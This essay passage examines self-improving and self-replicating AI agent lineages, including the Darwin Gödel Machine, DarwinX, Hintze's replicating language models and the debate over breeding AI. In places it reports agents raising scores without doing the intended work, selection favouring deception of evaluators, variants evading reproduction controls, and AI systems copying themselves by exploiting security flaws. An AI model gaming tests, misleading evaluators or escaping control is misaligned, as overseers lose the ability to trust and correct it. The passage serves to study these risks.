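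The tests also limit what selection can improve. Some DGM variants raised their score without doing the intended work. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety or robustness, repeated self-modification could amplify unwanted behaviour. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* similarly concludes that if misleading the evaluators adds to an agent's reproductive success, selection favours deception along with real ability. The paper recommends objective criteria over human judgement. The DGM's coding tests are objective, but they can only measure what someone thought to test.

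### Mutations with a purpose

In the DGM, o1 reads about a failure and proposes a remedy, whereas mutations in DNA don't arise because an organism needs them. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, meaning selection among existing agents, from Lamarckian evolution, in which successors inherit improvements an earlier agent learned. The DGM combines the two, since an agent's failures shape the code its children inherit.

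Directed edits greatly reduce the search, because random changes to a program would almost never produce a working tool for replacing text. But every lineage gets its ideas from the same model, so a kind of improvement that o1 never proposes is unlikely to appear anywhere in the archive. The prompt narrows the choice further by asking for one high-impact change and telling o1 not to force the agent to use particular tools.

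Directed edits also make it harder to measure selection. They add to the transmission term in the Price equation, so scores could rise even if the software chose parents at random. Zhang and colleagues didn't run that control. The closest they ran was the version without an archive, which ignored scores and always edited the latest working agent. It gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, which suggests that o1's proposals improved the agents little without a way to choose among the results.

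An agent's own score may also be the wrong basis for selection. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, long-term success depends on the lineage exponent, which measures how well a program's descendants do on average over many generations. A mediocre agent can therefore succeed if its descendants are excellent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), applies a similar idea by guiding its search by the performance of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants.

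### DarwinX: keeping old abilities and merging lineages

The DGM's archive doesn't combine discoveries from separate lineages. If one lineage develops a better edit tool and another develops a way to check its own output, neither can adopt the other's code. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to merge lineages. The system, built at Salesforce, also keeps the model fixed and changes the prompts, tools, skills and control code around it.

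They were concerned about path dependence, in which early edits limit what a lineage can become, and about edits that help with one kind of task while quietly breaking another. DarwinX therefore compares a child with its parent on each task. It adds up all the changes in success rate to get the net gain, and adds up the losses separately:

net gain > 0 and total loss ≤ δ

Suppose a child raises its success rate on one task from 0.2 to 0.8 but drops from 1.0 to 0.8 on another. Its net gain is 0.4 and its total loss is 0.2, so it passes only if the permitted loss, δ, is at least 0.2. A model then reviews the evidence, and the child must pass another round of tests before it can influence later generations.

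The repeated tests are necessary because scores are noisy. Bjarnason and colleagues, whom Zhang, Dai and colleagues cite, found that the same agent's SWE-bench score can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs. A single useful edit often raises the score by no more than that. Among 80 candidates, some will score well by luck, and a system that selects parents using a single result will build on them. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, DarwinX runs each task three times for initial screening and five times for confirmation.

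On this benchmark, DarwinX raised the success rate of Salesforce's agent from 75.5 to 83.2 percent with GPT-5.5. Of 88 tasks with results for both versions, 36 improved and nine got worse, though some of those differences are probably noise. The final agent had gained seven skills, all for checking its work. Zhang, Dai and colleagues can't determine how much each skill contributed, or whether it contributed at all, because the seven were selected together.

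The evidence for merging is mixed. On TerminalWorld, another command-line benchmark, the search used 94 training tasks, and the researchers then tested the results on 41 new ones with Claude Opus 4.8:

| Agent | New tasks solved, out of 41 |
|---|---|
| Before evolution | 25 |
| Four specialists from separate lineages | 24, 25, 26 and 27 |
| Merged agent | 28 |

The merged agent did best, but it solved only one more task than the strongest specialist, and its lead over the original agent isn't statistically significant (p = 0.45). All four specialists had scored highly during the search, yet one solved fewer new tasks than the agent they had started from. The rise in training score from 50.5 to 100 percent greatly overstated the improvement.

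DarwinX made its largest gain on WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, where its success rate rose from 43.5 to 93.0 percent, not counting successes that an audit rejected. The system tried to merge lineages several times but undid every merge, so all the progress came from one line of descent. Path dependence evidently isn't always a serious obstacle. The researchers didn't test the archive, the choice of parents and the merging separately, so it is unclear which of these helped.

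Merging doesn't remove passengers either. DarwinX combines the additions from both lineages, so a merged agent could inherit the passengers of both, provided they don't cause it to fail the tests. In sexual reproduction, by contrast, offspring receive only part of each parent's genes, so a useful gene can become separated from a harmful one nearby.

### Who does the selecting

In both systems, people choose the tests, and software they control selects which agents reproduce. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), calls this a breeder scenario. The paper contrasts it with an ecosystem scenario, in which nobody sets the criteria and selection arises from an open environment. Tierra, a much older simulation, is a small-scale example of an ecosystem scenario. Its programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing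 time, and some evolved into parasites.

Müller and colleagues describe some current methods, including the DGM, as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that people chose SWE-bench and Polyglot and that none of the agents reproduces on its own. He compares the DGM to a corn breeder. In July 2026 he made the same general argument in a letter to the journal, calling present AI domesticated.

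Boudry's description fits these experiments better. The agents in the DGM run in a sandbox and can't change the rules for choosing parents or keeping children. But unlike corn plants, they write their own variations. Some later systems give agents more control. Hyperagents can also edit how they modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). So far, developers have given agents much of the control over variation but have kept control of selection.

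The two sides also disagree about whether breeding AI is safe. Müller and colleagues argue that farmers bred animals and plants for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that any imperfect control on reproduction favours variants that can get around it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry replies that greater ability doesn't create a desire to escape. He argues that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than people without making them harder to control.

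The chess comparison is weaker for the DGM, which selects for skill at changing software. That skill would help an agent get around a software restriction, and a chess program has nothing like it. Boudry's point about motive still holds, since an agent in the DGM gains nothing by escaping. It might if someone ran the same loop with a test that rewarded agents for avoiding detection. Boudry would call this breeding by a person with bad intentions, not natural selection. The distinction helps identify who is responsible, but the agents could be just as harmful.

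Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, also argue that breeders can judge complex AI only by its "phenotype", or outward behaviour, and so will miss rare catastrophic failures. If an inherited fault appears once in 1,000 tasks, the DGM's 60-task test will miss it 94 percent of the time, and its 200-task test 82 percent of the time. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes this risk but notes that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics.

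Breeders of agents have an advantage here because they can read the code that changed between parent and child, which could reveal a fault that no test triggered. This works only while the changes remain understandable, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make them too complex to follow. It also doesn't help with the model's weights, which nobody can read this way.

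Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess whether a system can evolve, and list five properties to look for. The DGM has most of them:

| Property | In the DGM |
|---|---|
| Agents start new copies by themselves | No, the researchers' software starts each child |
| Successors inherit changes | Yes, through the code repository |
| Something produces new variants | Yes, the agents edit their own code |
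| Some variants reproduce more than others | Yes, according to their test scores and number of children |
| Agents can act on the outside world | Barely, since they have a shell but run in a sandbox |

The missing or limited properties depend more on the software around the agents than on the agents' abilities. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other computers by exploiting security flaws. Those systems didn't evolve, but a self-editing agent with the same ability wouldn't need researchers to start its children. Like them, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, although he expects that any that escaped would end up in a long arms race with defenders, as computer viruses have, rather than wipe out humanity.

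Rana and Singh also want developers to record how prompts, memories and tools pass from one version to the next. The DGM's archive already does this for its code, but an agent that reproduced outside the laboratory would have no reason to keep such a record.

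## Self-replicating language models: what mutation does to code and to comments

A capable model proposed every edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so that experiment provides little evidence about what happens when inherited text changes by accident. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), Arend Hintze of Dalarna University studied lineages in which most variation comes from accidents. The replicators are tiny language models, most with between 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, that do little except pass on a text. The text contains code, which has to run, and in most of the experiments it also contains comments, which Python ignores. The same kind of copying error can therefore affect both the code and the comments.

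### A text that trains its own copier

When prompted with "Let there be life!", a model emits a text that Hintze calls a genome. Software outside the model, which Hintze calls the box, runs the genome as a program that trains a new model. The genome is also the training data, so the new model learns to emit it in turn. John von Neumann had described the same double use in his theory of self-reproducing machines, which both follow and copy a description of themselves.

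Language models write by sampling. At each step the model gives every possible next character a probability, and software draws one. Even a model that has memorized its genome well sometimes produces a wrong character, and these errors are the mutations. The box fixes the amount of randomness, so a lineage can usually make fewer errors only by memorizing better. The box never inspects or edits a genome. Its sandbox prevents a program from copying the parent's model file, so everything an offspring inherits has to pass through the text.

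An offspring is viable if its genome runs and produces a trained model. Claude Opus 5.5, working as a coding agent, wrote the first genomes and ran the experiments. Hintze also gave other models a description of what the box does and asked each to write a genome. Five of nine flagship models wrote one whose offspring also replicated, but none of the 18 smaller models that Hintze ran locally did.

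### Seventeen errors, all fatal

The first genome has 1,791 bytes, or characters, nearly all of them code. Hintze sampled 20 offspring in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The other 17 contained errors, and none was viable. In one, the file name "offspring.model" had become "ox.tering.model", so the program saved the new model under a name the box doesn't look for.

The counts give a rough error rate. If each byte has the same chance ε of being wrong, and errors are independent, a genome of L bytes arrives intact with probability

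(1 − ε)^L

For this to equal 43/60 when L is 1,791, ε must be about 0.000186, or one error per 5,400 bytes. Even this low error rate killed more than a quarter of the offspring. At the same rate, a program of 10,000 bytes would be copied intact only 16 percent of the time.

The errors aren't independent, though. Four neighbouring letters are wrong in "ox.tering", probably because each character depends on the ones before it and the first mistake led to the rest. The estimate therefore better describes how often a burst of errors begins.

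Other software tolerates mutation better than this. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) examined 22 programs, 14 of them in production use, and found that over 30 percent of random mutations did not change the programs' test results. If 30 percent of the mutants in Hintze's lineage had been harmless, the chance of seeing 17 fatal ones in a row would have been about 0.2 percent. The genome is short and has few nonessential parts, which probably explains the difference. A larger program can have branches that rarely run, like the faulty one in Voyager's plank-crafting function, and an error there can persist unnoticed for many generations.

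### A typo that survived

Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments to the end of the same genome. In one viable mutant, the word "ever" in a comment had become "evs." All 20 of its children inherited the typo, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children. The mutation was harmless, whereas every error in the first lineage had ended the line that carried it.

Comments make exact copies of the genome rarer without making nonviable offspring more common. At one error in 5,400 bytes, the longer genome would be copied intact 59 percent of the time, down from 72 percent without comments. The code within it would still be copied intact 72 percent of the time, so about one offspring in eight would be viable but have a typo in its comments.

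The comparison with agents' notes is limited because nothing reads these comments, so errors in them have no effect. A model reading an agent's notes would probably understand one with "evs." in it, but might do real damage with one in which 10 had become 100. The replicators also copy their comments character by character, without summarizing or understanding them, so the experiment covers one source of error in the prose channel and leaves out the larger ones.

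### How many errors a lineage can survive

A lineage whose errors are fatal needs enough offspring to make up for the losses. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, express this as a replacement rate:

replacement rate = number of offspring × share of offspring without mutations

If all mutations are lethal and the rate is below 1, the lineage dies out.

Hintze deliberately built the next ancestor close to this limit. The first one had copied itself too well to leave much room for improvement, so the new one made exact copies only about 5.5 percent of the time. Hintze started with a population of 100 and gave every organism the same computing budget, part of which it used for its own training and the rest for offspring. The ancestor could produce 24 offspring, so its replacement rate was 24 × 0.055 = 1.32. With 18 offspring, the rate would have been 0.99, slightly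 too low to sustain the population through exact copies alone.

The population still came close to dying out. For each new generation, software drew 100 genomes at random from all the offspring, and in generations 1 to 3 only 7 to 12 of the 100 were viable. With 5.5 percent of offspring copied exactly, five or six of the viable genomes would be exact copies, and the others presumably carried harmless or helpful mutations. If only four organisms had survived, they would have left 96 offspring, including about five exact copies, just enough to carry on.

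The chemist Manfred Eigen introduced the error threshold in 1971 as a limit on how much information a genome can hold at a given mutation rate, according to Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*. The replacement rate gives a simple version of this limit. With k offspring and an error rate of ε per byte, the longest text that can maintain itself through exact copies has about

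L = ln(k) / ε

bytes. For 20 offspring and one error in 5,400 bytes, this is about 16,000. Doubling the number of offspring adds only 3,700 bytes, while halving the error rate doubles the limit. A lineage with a lot to pass on therefore gains more from copying accurately than from reproducing faster.

Bull and colleagues distinguish two possible results of too many errors. In an error catastrophe, the fittest type disappears because its copies are too often faulty, and the population survives as a less fit type that tolerates errors better. In an extinction, no type can replace itself. If every mutation is lethal, as in Hintze's first genome, there is no less fit type to take over, so extinction is the only possibility. An agent's notes are probably closer to an error catastrophe, since a lineage can keep running for a long time on notes that have lost most of their value.

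### Settings that tolerate errors

For selection to improve the poor replicator, some mutations had to change it without breaking it. Hintze therefore had the program compute its training settings, such as network size, from 48 comment lines. Python ignores these lines, but a small part of the program reads them and adds up their contributions, skipping any invalid lines. Several lines contribute to each setting, some raising it and others lowering it. If a setting of 9 were the sum of +10, −4 and +3, for example, an error that made the −4 line invalid would change the setting to 13, and the program would still run.

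Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 percent. Two mutations account for the rise:

| Generation | Effect of the mutation | Offspring | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (the ancestor) | 24 | 2 |
| 2 | Slightly larger network, longer training allowed | 21 | 12 |
| 3 | Faster learning, different stopping point | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made training use more resources, so its carrier could produce three fewer offspring than the ancestor, but many more of them were exact copies. All 88 viable organisms in the last generation had inherited both mutations. Each mutation had deleted the line break between two lines, which made both lines invalid. The mutations improved the replicator by destroying information, because some of the lost lines had kept its settings at poor values.

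By the same calculation as before, the error rate fell about 35-fold, from one byte in 950 to one in 33,000. Hintze describes only one such population, so the speed of the improvement may not be typical.

The outcome also depended on the selection criterion. In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how little compute they used in training. One mutant had lost its settings and barely trained its model, so it took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population was extinct one generation later. The Darwin Gödel Machine guards against this by admitting a child to its archive only if it can still edit code.

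An earlier experiment made the whole program tolerant of errors. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, evolved 1,000 small networks that classify handwritten digits and copy their own genomes. Each genome is a string of 100 zeros and ones, which a separate network translates into Python code. This translator was trained on randomly altered strings, so it learned to produce working code despite errors. Most mutations then had little or no effect on the program, though some were still fatal. Over 6,000 generations, the number of mutations per copy fell from about 7 to 0.04, and the networks also became more tolerant of the mutations that remained.

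Selection can favour such tolerance even when it somewhat reduces performance. Wilke describes an effect called "survival of the flattest", in which a slightly less fit type outcompetes a fitter one at high mutation rates because its mutants do nearly as well as it does, while most of the fitter type's offspring are much worse than their parent.

Prose can give programs a similar tolerance for mutation if a model translates it into code. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) evolved rules for trading futures contracts. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters changes a plain-language description of the rules and translates it into a program. Software then tests the program on past market data. The next generation inherits the description. The researchers measured the size of a mutation by counting how often the parent and child programs gave different trading signals.

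Mutations to the description preserved more of the parent's performance than mutations to code that changed behaviour by the same amount, as long as the change was small or moderate. Searches that mutated descriptions also found good programs somewhat faster than those of a matching model that edited code directly, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). Descriptions tolerate mutation because the researchers didn't use the translator until it produced valid programs more than 95 percent of the time, so a new wording seldom led to a program that couldn't run.

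### What three lineages kept and lost

Genomes can also carry content unrelated to replication. Hintze gave three lineages different content and followed each for longer, replacing the parent at every step with one of its best offspring.

| Content | Did selection depend on it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A controller for a simple game | Yes | Perfect at step 107 |
| A short story | No | Lost its title and 40 percent of its length in 300 steps |
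| 100 facts, one per line | No | 26 lines mutated in 300 steps |

The controller has to catch narrow falling blocks and avoid wide ones. Its sensors have a blind spot in the middle, so it can't always tell the two apart from one sensor reading and has to use earlier readings too. In the genome, the controller is a row of 64 letters that the box reads as a table of responses. The first version handled 47.5 percent of the trials correctly, about the same as a random controller. Within eight steps the lineage had passed 77.5 percent, the best score possible without memory, and by step 107 it made no mistakes.

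Any row of letters is a valid controller, so errors there can't be fatal. The ancestor also trained its offspring to vary these letters. Each offspring differed from its parent in about four of the 64 letters, and on average 16 of 20 offspring were identical to the parent everywhere else. The letters mutated roughly 900 times as often as the other bytes. Hintze compares this to disease-causing bacteria, some of which have a few highly mutable sites in an otherwise stable genome. The language model didn't make the search faster, since a simple program that mutated the letters did about equally well.

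The story was an abridged version of Ambrose Bierce's *Moxon's Master*, stored as comments. It accumulated small errors, such as "answe" for "answer", and two large deletions shortened it from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. Selection may have favored these deletions, because it rewarded copying with fewer resources in this lineage, and a shorter genome takes fewer resources to copy. The resources used per copy fell more than 20,000-fold over the whole run, mostly for reasons other than the deletions. If every token in memory uses resources, agents could lose unused notes in the same way, even if nobody selects against the notes themselves.

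The facts let Hintze test copying and knowledge separately. A model trained only on its genome reproduced all 100 lines but couldn't answer any of the questions in them. Hintze then had the program also train the model on each question separately, and the ancestor answered all 100. After 300 steps, 74 lines were still intact and the lineage answered 84 questions, so at least ten of the damaged lines still worked. Most errors were in the questions. One line now asked about the "Sporo played at Wimbledon" but still gave the answer as tennis.

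If the lines kept mutating at this rate, half of them would be damaged after about 690 steps. This figure comes from one lineage and applies to stray characters, which are easy to recognize as mistakes. When a model deliberately rewrites text, the result is fluent but shifts in a particular direction, as in the telephone game. Programs can shift this way too. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) found that programs settle into a few recurring forms when a language model mutates them repeatedly without selection.

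Code can also drift when its effects don't influence selection. Selection in the controller's lineage depended only on the game score. A mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed for each copy, and it persisted. At step 97, the code that varies the controller became unable to write three of its 12 letters. The lineage still reached a perfect score ten steps later. Because repairing the fault could not raise that score, selection would not favor a repair. A new task that required the missing letters might reveal the fault.

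### Selection against mutation itself

Each fatal error wastes an offspring, so selection favours organisms that make fewer errors. In another experiment, Hintze tested the extreme case, in which organisms copy their weights directly. Each model outputs a program that copies the weights file, makes small random changes to the weights and saves the result as the offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, testing the organisms on the block-catching game.

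The controllers improved from 50 percent of trials correct to an average of 57 to 60 percent, then stalled. A change to the weights could alter the controller or the copying program, and most changes that had any effect damaged the program. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out. Another 12 froze, with no child's weights differing from its parent's for 20 generations. In all 12, a mutation had turned most of the instruction for changing the weights into a comment, so the program still ran but made perfect copies.

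These copies took over because their children had no new mutations that could kill them, but this also meant they couldn't improve any further. Hintze then tried to prevent freezing by giving a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent. All 80 populations in this follow-up died out.

The same thing happens in digital organisms that don't use language models. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, used Avida, a system in which small self-copying programs compete. They found that a rate of about 4.6 mutations per genome led to the most adaptation over about 15,000 generations. But when organisms with this rate competed against otherwise identical ones that never mutated, the ones without mutations won all 50 contests, each in fewer than 40 generations.

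Mutation rates can evolve to be too low because harmful mutations reduce an organism's success at once, while a beneficial one may take many generations to appear. Clune and colleagues found that rates evolved to nearly the best value in simple environments where improvement required passing through much worse forms only briefly or not at all. When improvement required passing through a long series of worse forms, the rates fell far below the best value. Programs are probably closer to the second case, because most changes to a program make it worse before a further change can make it better.

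Living things never reach a mutation rate of zero. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reviews one explanation, the drift barrier. When mutations are already rare, making them slightly rarer helps an organism so little that chance outweighs selection, especially in a small population. Computers have no such barrier, so an agent's files don't change until something rewrites them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers' software requests an edit in every round. A lineage without such a requirement would need some other reason to keep changing, and selection may favour members that don't change in the short term.

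### A larger model teaches its child

The models in these experiments encode little besides their own genomes, and they are far smaller than those used in working agents. Hintze therefore also tested Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a general-purpose model that can answer questions and write simple programs. With 0.6 billion parameters, it is still tiny by current standards.

The parent model's developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, which it can't reproduce for its offspring. The child started with random weights and learned instead from text its parent wrote, imitating the probabilities the parent gave to each next token. It also trained on the 14,258-byte genome at regular intervals.

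After 2 billion tokens, the child copied the genome almost perfectly. Of 16 offspring genomes, 13 were viable and 11 were exact copies, which corresponds to about one error in 38,000 bytes. To measure how much of the parent's ability had passed on, Hintze used seven standard benchmarks and subtracted what a model would score by guessing:

recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

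On a test with four choices, for example, guessing gives 25 percent. If the parent scored 75 percent and the child 43, the recovery would be 18/50, or 0.36. This was also the actual average over the seven benchmarks, so the child had only about a third of its parent's margin over chance. Other tests showed similar losses:

| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Facts answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
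| Easy Python functions, attempts passed (%) | 81 | 39 |
| Medium Python functions, attempts passed (%) | 64 | 14 |
| Hard Python functions, attempts passed (%) | 34 | 0 |

The child model reproduced half of the facts its parent was most confident about and a quarter of the others. The facts the parent rarely expressed were the most likely to be lost, so other children trained the same way would probably lose mostly the same facts.

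The genome survived better than the knowledge because the child saw the exact genome repeatedly, but saw a given fact only if the parent happened to write about it. It mattered little that the genome was code. A fact written into the genome would presumably also have survived as text, but the lineage with 100 facts showed that the child might then be able to recite it without being able to use it.

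More training would help, but it is unclear how much. The curve that best fits the results levels off at a recovery of 0.41, but a straight line fits them about as well. Hintze measured only the first generation in full. One grandchild came from a genome that a child had emitted, which differed from the original only in its layout. But there wasn't enough computing power to carry out the genome's instructions properly, so the grandchild trained on just 100 million tokens, and none of its own offspring was viable.

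Most agents avoid these losses because their successors run on the same weights. A lineage that had to train its own models would face them in every generation, and training the child on 2 billion tokens took about two days on a data-centre processor. The lineage would also need a model that could write the genome. The smallest model that could do this in Hintze's tests had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model that taught its child.
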